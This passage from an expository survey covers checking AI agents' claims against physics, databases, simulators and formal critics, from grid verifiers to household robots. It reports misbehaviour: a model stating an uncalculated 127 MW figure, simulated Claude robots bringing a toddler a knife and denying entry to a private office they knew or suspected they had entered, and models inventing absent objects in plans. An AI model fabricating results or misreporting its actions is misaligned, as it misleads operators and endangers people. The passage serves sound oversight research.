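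A suspicion score of, say, 4.7 means nothing until we know what scores honest claims get. GridAnchor therefore keeps the scores of clean claims from days that it did not use for training, and turns each new score into a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (1 + number of clean scores).

If 3 of 199 clean scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* = (3 + 1)/200 = 0.02, where the added 1 counts the new claim itself. If that claim is clean, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 2% chance of getting a p-value of 0.02 or less. This holds for any scoring method, but with a bad one, many hallucinations will not get low p-values.

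GridAnchor keeps a separate set of clean scores for each of six kinds of claim. When Bahi and Masrur pooled the scores, the overall false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%, but the rates for individual kinds of claim ranged from 0.6% to 26%.

At every step the verifier tests about 300 claims together. If it flagged every p-value below 0.1, it would flag about 30 of them even when nothing was wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure avoids this by making the threshold depend on how many small p-values there are. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with *q* × *i*/*m*, where *q* is a level chosen in advance. It then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and flags that claim and all those before it. With five claims and *q* = 0.1:

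| Rank *i* | p-value | Threshold 0.1 × *i*/5 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections. Here that is the expected share of flagged claims that are clean, with the share counted as zero when the verifier flags nothing. Under the right conditions, the rate is at most *q*, or 10%.

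One of those conditions concerns how the p-values depend on each other. They all use the same clean scores, so if those scores happen to be unusually low, every p-value will be too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid under this kind of dependence. Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values into a single test of whether anything is wrong, gives too many false alarms. When there are three times as many new claims as clean scores, and both numbers are large, a Fisher test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

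Bates and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of clean scores, while an operator has only one. With 199 scores and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator's real rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. They offer a stricter p-value that is valid for a chosen share of such sets, say 90%, but it sometimes misses more outliers.

The other condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the score of a new clean claim among the stored clean scores would not change their joint probability. A new season, a replaced meter or a retrained agent can violate this condition, and the operator then needs new clean scores.

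Exchangeability also fails during a hallucination, when the operator needs the alarm to be precise. The residuals link neighbouring claims, so one false voltage makes the correct claims around it look suspicious. At a nominal rate of 5%, GridAnchor wrongly flagged 5.07% of clean claims on steps without an injected hallucination and 16.74% of those on steps with one. The false discovery rate, meant to stay at 10%, was 10.7% on steps without an injected hallucination and 46.8% on steps with one.

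Even these figures understate how often individual flags are wrong, because they count steps without any flag as zero. On steps where GridAnchor flagged something, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were clean. An operator could take a flag as a reason to check the whole message, but not as proof that the flagged number is the wrong one.

### Tracing the source and repairing the action

After flagging a claim, GridAnchor estimates which agent made the original mistake. It identified the right agent in 82.2% of the steps with an injected hallucination, and in 94.7% of those steps where it had flagged at least one claim. Simply choosing the first flagged agent in the chain was right in only 64.5% of cases, because a false voltage also casts doubt on the forecast before it.

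The verifier then works down the chain:

1. It replaces flagged forecasts with the last values that passed the check.
2. It runs the estimator again on the corrected forecast. If a voltage is still suspicious, it substitutes its own reconstruction.
3. If any of the dispatcher's inputs have changed, it asks the dispatcher again.
4. If the new action is also suspicious, it looks for the smallest change to that action that keeps every predicted voltage within the limits, less a safety margin.

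A repaired action has to keep the predicted voltage below about 1.043 instead of 1.05, a margin of 0.0067. Bahi and Masrur first derived a margin of 0.0017 from tests with clean voltage estimates. It covered the actual error in only a third of the repairs, because the estimates are worse when something has just gone wrong. They then recalibrated on repairs made while the system was running, and the resulting 0.0067 margin covered the error in 95.6% of them, close to the intended 95%. During hallucinations by the forecaster or the estimator, it covered only 84%. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the voltage estimates rather than the linear approximation, so a more exact model of the circuit would not have helped much.

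In the worst incident without protection, a unit or scale error by the dispatcher raised voltages at seven buses, to as high as 1.067 per unit. No meter was faulty, and no agent reported a problem. With GridAnchor, the same step ended at 1.043 per unit.

### Detection and safety on the simulated grid

Bahi and Masrur compared detectors by average precision. Each detector ranks the messages from most to least suspicious. For each hallucinated message, they calculate the share of messages ranked at or above it that are hallucinated, and average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one would score about 0.04 here because 3.7% of the messages were hallucinated.

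| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder (learns what normal messages look like) | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency (recomputes each message several times) | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency, given the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Full simulation of the grid | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |

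GridAnchor's overall lead over the autoencoder is well within the margin of error. GridAnchor also had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled with the tolerances, while the ordinary baselines had no information about how large an error had to be to count. When Bahi and Masrur gave the self-consistency check the same information, it did better than GridAnchor, although that difference is not significant either.

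The columns for the separate agents are more informative than the totals. GridAnchor did best on voltages and actions, which physics constrains tightly. Recomputing the forecast with several independently trained models worked better for the load at a single bus, because physics constrains it only very loosely. Bahi and Masrur sensibly suggest combining the two methods.

The agents' own mistakes were harder to find than the injected ones. GridAnchor flagged all 18 cases in which the dispatcher misstated its curtailment, but only 26.9% of the forecaster's natural errors about load. Most of those errors affected too little power to show up in the meter readings. When natural errors were counted as hallucinations, GridAnchor's average precision fell to 0.457 and the autoencoder's to 0.489.

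The safety results look better. Over 16 test days with injected hallucinations, the unprotected system left about 100 of nearly 150,000 bus-steps (0.07%) outside the voltage band, where a bus-step is one bus during one quarter-hour. GridAnchor left none. But two much simpler detectors, a classical test for bad data and the full simulation, left only 0.0002% when they used the same procedure for asking again and repairing. A filter that corrected every action without detecting anything also prevented all violations, though it curtailed 50.0 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 MWh for GridAnchor. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from correcting the action, while good detection mainly reduces the amount of renewable energy curtailed.

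All of these results come from simulation, and the same grid model was used both to stand in for the physical grid and to label claims as false. GridAnchor takes about 9 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for real use. When Bahi and Masrur moved it to a second simulated network without retraining, it scored 0.719, while the self-consistency check, refitted to that network, scored 0.783.

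### Errors that spread between agents

An error that reaches the next agent does not necessarily grow. Bahi and Masrur injected 257 hallucinations into the forecaster and the estimator during the unprotected runs, and only 3 led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions originated with the dispatcher itself. The dispatcher reads summaries for each zone, which may reduce the effect of an error at a single bus. A chain whose last agent depended on one critical reading would presumably be more vulnerable.

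*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of two or three general language models that revised each other's answers on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The study scored how far the claims departed from reference facts. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims the study traced, the next model corrected or weakened 54.6% and amplified only 7.3%. But it deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15.2%, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

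The improvement may have little to do with revision. LLaMA-3-70B's average score over the whole study is identical to the third model's score in the chain, and GPT-5.3's average is identical to the first model's. The models apparently always ran in the same order, so the decline in scores could mean that LLaMA writes answers that score lower on this measure. The models also had no measurements to check their answers against.

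*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that groups of agents with a verification step limit errors better than agents that work independently. However, a verifier that checks only when the agents disagree would miss an error caused by a broken gauge they all rely on, because they would agree on the wrong reading.

In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) compared checking close votes with checking the same number of votes at random, for nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure raises every agent's error rate. If the rate rises to 80%, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for random checks. If it rises to 90%, checking close votes does worse, leaving 9.98% wrong compared with 9.41%, because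 the worst errors now produce a clear majority and so go unchecked. A residual from an independent meter doesn't have this weakness, since it can be large no matter how many agents agree.

### Chemistry, and numbers without a source

Chemists can check many claims against databases as well as physical laws. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer, looks them up, and sends the model the correct value if a check fails. Across four models, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all the improvement came from two open models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 already made few such errors.

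They also worked out what limits this kind of correction. If *e*₀ is the error rate at the start, the rate afterwards is

*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *r<sub>d</sub>r<sub>p</sub>*) + (1 − *e*₀)*φρ*,

where *r<sub>d</sub>* is the share of errors that the verifier detects and *r<sub>p</sub>* the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. The last term covers correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake (*φ*) and the model then spoils (*ρ*). For formulas, *r<sub>d</sub>* was 0.82 and *r<sub>p</sub>* 0.97, which gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5% without the last term.

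Repair worked 80% to 97% of the time for every kind of claim, but detection rates ranged from 19% to 94%. The verifier caught none of the 57 errors in one model's claims about formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms), so it did not improve those claims. Polat and colleagues then added a detector that flagged claims when repeated answers disagreed. This raised detection of formation energy errors to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve because the detector could not supply correct values and also flagged many correct claims.

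A verifier can also flag a correct claim when the claim and the reference value aren't directly comparable. Polat and colleagues' verifier flagged 116 claims about band gaps, the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material. In 107 of these cases, the model had given the correct experimental value, but the database held values calculated by a method known to give results 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. The tank would have the same problem if the model gave the depth from the floor and the gauge measured it from an outlet 30 cm higher.

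When the model supplies all of the figures, residuals can be zero even though the figures are wrong. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a chemistry record gave a volume as 2.75 litres where the context implied millilitres. The model accepted the figure, concluded that a different ingredient would run out first, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. The corrected yield is about 55.5%. Each step followed from the one before, so checking for internal consistency would not have caught the error.

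In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) conclude that a model can fool a checker that accepts values from it. In their system, the model only proposes a design. A fixed physics program computes the relevant quantities from inputs the model can't change, and returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown". It certified no bad designs in 80 trials meant to trick it. A verifier for the tank would therefore read the inlet meter directly instead of taking the inflow from the model's report.

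A simpler check is to confirm only where a number came from. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an assistant for studies of new grid connections, reports that a language model said one bus could take about 127 MW of load when it had not run the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The assistant now sends such questions to the calculation program and scans each answer for megawatt figures that no analysis produced. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that a system should report a numerical result only if a trusted solver produced it and it passes verification. Verification is necessary because a solver that works correctly will still give a wrong result if its input is wrong.

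### Simulating the whole plant

Some claims are predictions, such as that lowering a setpoint will stop an alarm. A verifier can test these on a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant that starts from the plant's current state. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) did this in *OperAItor* for a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. Language models proposed corrective actions, and the twin simulated each one for 30 minutes and compared the result with doing nothing.

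In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and a model with no check on its decisions lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes with no intervention. When a digital twin was used to check decisions, the system reduced throughput instead, and enough liquid stayed in the drum until the leak ended.

The overall results were much less clear. The table gives the number of scenarios that ended in a plant stop, which was 18 without any agent. The rules check things such as evidence and authority, but they don't predict what the action will do.

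| Model proposing the actions | No check | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, deciding after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

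The twin prevented several stops when the model could keep intervening, and hardly any otherwise. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. Their twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, whereas a twin of a real plant would be less accurate. They paused the simulation during each decision, which took GPT-5 nano around two minutes even in the quicker set-up, while a real plant would keep running.

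Language models now also write digital twins, which are simulations of physical systems, and these need checking too. In *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, Joo, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to specify 14 air-conditioning systems from plain-language descriptions. The first check catches impossible values, such as a supply temperature of 16 °C written as 16 K. The next two test whether the simulation can be built and whether its values settle. For systems with a drying wheel, the moisture leaving one air stream must match the moisture entering the other to within 5%.

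The last check compares the result with a reference model hidden from the language model. To set the tolerances, Joo and colleagues changed the size of each component in the reference by 20% and recorded how much the temperatures, dew points and air flows shifted. After up to three rounds of repairs, seven of the eight language models produced a working simulation in at least 80% of trials, but the share that matched the reference ranged from 50.0% to 98.6%. About half of the failed trials settled into the wrong steady state. A simulation can conserve energy and water and still describe a plant with the wrong equipment. A verifier that relied on such a simulation would reject true claims.

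### Why a stale message passes

GridAnchor performed worst on stale messages. If the forecaster repeats its message from an hour ago, all the load and generator values are consistent with one another because they did occur together. Only the change since then can leave a residual, and if the weather and demand have barely moved, that change is no larger than ordinary meter noise. GridAnchor had an average precision of 0.224 on stale replays alone. The self-consistency check scored above 0.93 on every type of hallucination because it recomputes each message from current inputs.

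Control engineers know this problem from replay attacks, in which an intruder records normal sensor readings and plays them back later. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) explains that, in a plant running steadily, the recording has the same statistics as live data, so the standard test on squared residuals cannot distinguish them. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), that test works only if the mismatch between the recording and the controller's predictions grows over time, but in a stable system the mismatch dies away.

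The usual remedy is a physical watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands. On the tank, the software would vary the pump speed slightly and check that the level responds. An old recording shows the response to old variations, so it won't match the current ones. The variations also keep the pump from running at its best setting.

A model that repeats an old reading by mistake is easier to catch than an intruder who replays one deliberately. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) lists time stamps as one alternative to watermarks. A time stamp can expose the model's mistake if it comes from the sensor, but a model that copies yesterday's reading may well put today's date on it.

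Software can also track which values depend on which. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a platform for designing chemical plants, marks a result as out of date when one of its inputs changes. When a plant's capacity was increased, it marked the simulation and 105 values for the plant's streams. It missed most of the documents later in the chain of dependencies, because its checks stop at the first broken layer until someone repairs that layer.

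## Plans that refer to things that are not there

A plan can depend on a false claim without stating it. The step "press the start button on the dishwasher" makes sense only if there is a dishwasher. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen without one. If the model plans as though the dishwasher existed, the robot may leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

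### Tasks that do not fit the room

HEAL tests for this failure using only text, so misreading an image cannot explain the model's errors. The model receives a task and a list of the objects in a simulated home, with each object's current and possible states. It writes goals in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must be true over time. Each goal is about either one object ("the washing machine is on") or two ("the soap is inside the washing machine"). Other software would turn these goals into movements, so an object that the model invents would affect every later stage.

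Chakraborty and colleagues took tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and altered them to produce 2,574 prompts with four kinds of mismatch between task and scene:

- The task mentions an irrelevant object that is not in the scene. For example, an instruction to put books on a shelf adds a warning not to bump into the printer.
- An object that the task needs is missing from the scene, such as the books that the robot should pack into a carton.
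- The scene lists an object under another name, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- The objects come from an unrelated scene, so nothing the task needs is present.

Their main measure, which they borrowed from research on image captions, is

hallucination rate = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned.

Suppose the task is to put a book on a shelf, and the scene contains only a scanner, a table and a floor. A model that writes "the book is on the shelf" mentions two objects, both absent, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it also mentions the table and the floor, the rate falls to 50%, although it has still invented the same two objects. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also report the share of objects known to be absent that appear in the output.

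The table gives the first measure for five of the 12 models in VirtualHome, where the tasks are more complex than in BEHAVIOR.

| Model | Original task | Distractor added | Object removed | Object renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
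| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B rarely invented an object when the task fitted the scene, but when nothing in the scene fitted the task, more than a third of the objects it mentioned were absent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best and was the only model that sometimes explicitly refused, for instance by saying that the phone in the task was not on the object list. But by the second measure, it still named 20% of the absent objects in unrelated scenes, compared with 60% for Llama-3.3-70B.

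Reasoning did not help with unrelated scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated twice as often with reasoning as without it. Two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 also did worse in VirtualHome than ordinary models of the same family and size, though one of them did better in BEHAVIOR. Reasoning about how to complete a task may also give a model more opportunity to invent whatever the task lacks. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

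Some of the errors that HEAL counts as hallucinations are hardly false beliefs. When the task included the warning about the printer, one model wrote the goal "the robot is not touching the printer". HEAL counts this as a hallucination, but a robot with that goal would do nothing wrong. Similarly, a model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has the right object but the wrong name. The wrong name could still make a program fail when it looks the object up, but a table of synonyms would fix that. The columns for removed objects and unrelated scenes are therefore the most informative, because the right response in those cases is usually to plan nothing.

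### Feedback, and a shower in place of a washing machine

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to correct three small models by showing them feedback and asking for a new answer. General advice helped only a little. When the feedback named each hallucinated object, the share of absent objects mentioned fell from 61–81% to at most 5% for distractors, but only from 66–71% to 25–42% for unrelated scenes. In those scenes, the models often kept planning with objects that the feedback had just identified as missing.

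The difference makes sense because a model can delete the printer and still have a plan for the books, but deleting everything missing from an unrelated scene would leave it with no plan. It would then have to give up the task, which these models rarely did. Software that can identify the absent objects can reject the plan without relying on the model to revise it.

Checking that every object in a plan exists does not ensure that the plan fits the task. In one HEAL example, the task was to turn on a washing machine, but the scene contained only a bathroom and a shower. The model wrote the goal that the shower should be on, and its hallucination rate was zero because the shower existed. Another model correctly noted that there was no cat to stroke, but then set a goal of picking up some clothes. HEAL stopped at written goals, so no robot acted on them, but a robot that turned on the shower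 could have flooded the floor or scalded someone. The error resembles the forced mapping in DiagFlowBench, where models recommended a real flowchart step that did not apply.

### From written plans to moving robots

General-purpose models can now control robots directly, so a mistaken plan can make a robot move. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts over ten tasks and played the right melody on a toy piano every time. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

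To find false beliefs, researchers have to compare the model's actions with the evidence it had. A failed movement alone does not show a false belief, since a robot can drop a plate even when it has located the rack correctly.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, come closer to doing this. In work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, they tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

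A written hypothetical is easier because it states that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife. A model controlling a robot has to infer both from camera images. A model that correctly judges that toddlers should not be given knives can therefore still hand one over if it misidentifies the knife. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the gap between text and robot results mainly to this kind of misunderstanding. The number of knives delivered does not show how many of the 30 cases were misperceptions, since a model might also have recognised the knife and delivered it anyway.

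The office case is different because the model already had some indication that it had entered. If it knew, its denial was a lie. If it only suspected, its evidence did not support a flat denial, and "I may have gone in" would have been accurate. The figure of 62 combines both cases. A better camera would not be enough to fix either one, because the model's report did not reflect the information it already had. An operator who needs to know where the robot went should read its position log.

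Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures, and they warn that their figures do not reflect real-world failure rates. The results still show that a model can pass a written safety test and then fail repeatedly in the same situation when it has to perceive and act.

Two other recent benchmarks found similar gaps. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests robots in 91 hazardous household scenes drawn partly from product safety standards and home-insurance surveys. In one example, GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk but did not behave safely when it controlled the robot, so misperception alone cannot explain the failure. *SayDo* (2026) compares how six models behave in chat and when controlling a robot, using eleven simulated tasks with hazards such as mixing bleach and acid or lighting a fire near fabric. It uses language models to classify whether the tested model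 noticed the hazard and whether it suspected an evaluation. Recording what the model noticed helps separate errors of perception from errors of conduct, although the classifiers can also make mistakes.

These benchmarks also have to allow for incompetence. A robot that cannot pick up a knife cannot hand one to a toddler, so it will look safer than a more capable robot with the same judgement. *Look Before You Jump In* makes this point and asks researchers to account for a model's ability to carry out tasks. Safety scores could therefore get worse for a while as models become better at handling objects.

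### Scoring actions by feasibility

Developers have tried to stop bad plans before they reach the motors. An early and influential method was SayCan, by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", each with a short description. SayCan chooses among them as follows:

1. A language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step towards the user's request.
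2. A separate network, which the researchers trained on the robot's successes and failures, estimates from the current camera image how likely the skill is to succeed.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.
4. The software adds that skill to the text of the plan and repeats the process until the highest-scoring option is to stop.

The language model only scores actions that the robot has, so it can no longer invent one. The second number supplies the grounding. If there is no sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" should get a low score even if it fits the request well.

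On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% and completed 60%. Removing the feasibility estimates lowered the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%. The gap between planning and completion came from errors in the movements.

SayCan has more trouble when no available action is right. The invented numbers below illustrate how it could handle HEAL's missing washing machine.

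| Skill | Fits the request | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the washing machine | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Turn on the shower | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Pick up the towel | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Stop | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The feasibility estimate correctly rules out the washing machine, which leaves the shower with the highest product. The rule selects the option with the highest product even when every product is low. A minimum score would help, but someone would have to choose it, and the language model's numbers also depend on how long and how common each description is.

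In *SafePilot*, Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) also object that SayCan judges each step separately and so cannot ensure that the whole plan works. Suppose a robot has to store a tin at the back of a cupboard and a jar at the front. Putting the jar in first is useful and feasible, but then the robot can no longer reach the back. Lin and colleagues later extended SayCan's approach to plans of several steps, but without a formal guarantee.

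Choosing one step at a time helps SayCan because the robot takes a new image before each choice. If someone removes the sponge halfway through, the next scores can change. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) builds on this by also giving the language model text reports on whether the last step succeeded and what is now in the scene.

### External critics

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) objected more generally to letting language models plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they argued that these models produce plausible plans from memory and cannot reliably tell whether a plan works, even when it is their own. They proposed using the model for ideas and having other programs, which they called critics, check them.

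In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan for a problem that people have specified. Hard critics test requirements that the plan must meet, for example that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the plan finishes in time. Soft critics can judge matters such as style or the user's preferences. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan or the loop reaches its limit on attempts and ends without one. This guarantees that any returned plan passes the hard critics' tests, but not that it is right about facts the critics don't check.

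The classic test is a puzzle in which an arm has to stack blocks in a given order. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of these problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a standard plan checker, it solved 82% of them and 70% of a set of delivery problems. But when the researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names without changing the puzzle's logic, GPT-4 with the checker solved only about 10%, because it proposed too few correct plans for the checker to accept.

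Self-criticism helps much less than an external checker. In an earlier experiment with 100 block problems, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 40 without feedback, 55 when it criticised its own plans and 88 with the external checker. It accepted most of the invalid plans when it was its own critic. HEAL's results with general advice are consistent with this, although the tasks were different.

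Later results weakened the title's claim that language models can't plan. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems without a critic. They also gave OpenAI's o1 100 problems that had no solution. o1 identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. So the case for critics was then strongest for impossible tasks, which also caused trouble in HEAL. Newer models may have improved on those too.

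When the washing machine is missing, a critic that compares the objects in the plan with those in the room would reject any step that uses the machine, but it would accept a plan that turns on the shower instead, because the shower is in the room. To reject that plan too, a critic has to check whether the final state is the one the user wanted, with the washing machine on. It can do this only if the goal comes unchanged from the user's request. In HEAL, the language model wrote the goal itself, and that goal was to have the shower on, so even a perfect checker would have accepted the plan.

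### Translating instructions into formal rules

The SafePilot framework depends heavily on this kind of translation. Its users state a task and its rules in ordinary language, following a set format, and the framework then works through these steps:

1. A program called the discriminator judges whether the task is too hard for the language model to plan in one go. If so, the framework splits it into smaller tasks and later joins the plans.
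2. The language model translates the rules into logical formulas.
3. The language model writes a complete plan.
4. A verifier checks the plan against the formulas.
5. If the plan breaks a rule, the framework explains in ordinary language which steps were fine, which were not and why. The language model then writes a new plan from the beginning.
6. The loop ends when a plan passes or the number of attempts reaches its limit.

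SafePilot uses first-order logic to describe objects and their relations, as in "for every block, the arm may pick it up only if it is holding nothing". It uses linear temporal logic, the notation from HEAL, to describe what happens over time. Linear temporal logic has four main operators, shown here for the water tank.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X *φ* | *φ* holds in the next state | X (inlet closed) |
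| G *φ* | *φ* holds in every state from now on | G (level below 2.5 m) |
| F *φ* | *φ* holds at some point | F (tank full) |
| *φ* U *ψ* | *φ* holds until *ψ* does, and *ψ* eventually holds | (pump off) U (outlet open) |

A plan is a list of actions *a*₁, …, *a<sub>n</sub>*. Starting from the initial state *s*₀, each action leads to a new state,

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *T*(*s<sub>i−1</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*),

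where *T* is a model of what actions do. The plan is valid if the state before each action meets that action's preconditions, every state along the way satisfies the rules, and *s<sub>n</sub>* is a goal state. For example, a plan that starts the pump and then opens the outlet reaches the same final state as one that does these in the opposite order. The verifier rejects the first plan because it breaks the last rule in the table.

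Xu and colleagues prefer checking complete plans to the method of Yang and colleagues, which checks each step as the language model writes it and continues from the last good one. A series of permitted steps can still lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached. Starting the plan again avoids this but discards the parts that were right. GridAnchor, a verifier for power grids, instead makes the smallest change that brings a bad action within the limits.

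A plan can pass a formal check and still refer to an absent object. HEAL's models wrote their goals in linear temporal logic too, and many of those goals still referred to absent objects. Whether SafePilot would catch such an object depends on where the initial state, *s*₀, comes from. If cameras or an inventory supply it, "open the dishwasher" fails its precondition because there is no dishwasher. If the model supplies it, the initial state includes the invented dishwasher, and the verifier checks the plan as if the dishwasher existed.

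Translating instructions into formulas is the other weak point. Suppose an operator writes "don't run the pump unless the outlet is open" and the model turns this into the rule in the table. That rule forbids running the pump before the outlet first opens, but permits it after someone closes the outlet again. The correct formula is G (pump on → outlet open). The verifier would enforce the wrong rule without reporting an error. An engineer should therefore read the formulas before anyone relies on them, which is feasible for a plant with twenty fixed rules but not for a household robot that gets new instructions all day. Xu and colleagues support their framework with two case studies, which can't show how often translation goes wrong across many kinds of task.

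### Asking a person

Sometimes a plan is uncertain because the instruction is ambiguous. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, checking the scene won't show which one the user meant, though a cautious robot would avoid the metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask.

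The language model first writes several possible next steps, and the software adds a final choice, "an option not listed here". The software then presents these options to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model gives to each option's letter. It keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person.

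The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the family of methods that GridAnchor also uses to set its alarms. Suppose the developers want to keep the right option at least 85% of the time and have 99 practice scenes in which they know the right option. They sort these scenes by the probability the model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest. The 85th value, say 0.15, becomes the threshold. As with GridAnchor's p-values, the ranking ensures that the right option in a new scene of the same kind has at least an 85% chance of reaching the threshold.

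If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.38 to the metal one, both pass the threshold and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead. Unlike the confidence thresholds in the section on training, this one does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A model that often gives the right answer a low probability will get a low threshold and ask more often.

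If each of five steps independently had an 85% chance of being right, all five would be right only 44% of the time, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a right option anywhere in the sequence. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached about the success rate its users had chosen and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the other methods.

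The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step. It also assumes that new scenes resemble the practice ones, and HEAL's mismatches would violate this assumption if no practice scene lacked a necessary object. When the washing machine is missing, the right choice is "an option not listed here". A model that never needed that choice in practice may give it almost no probability, and the robot will then turn on the shower without asking. Developers can address this by including impossible requests among the practice scenes, about as often as users will make them.

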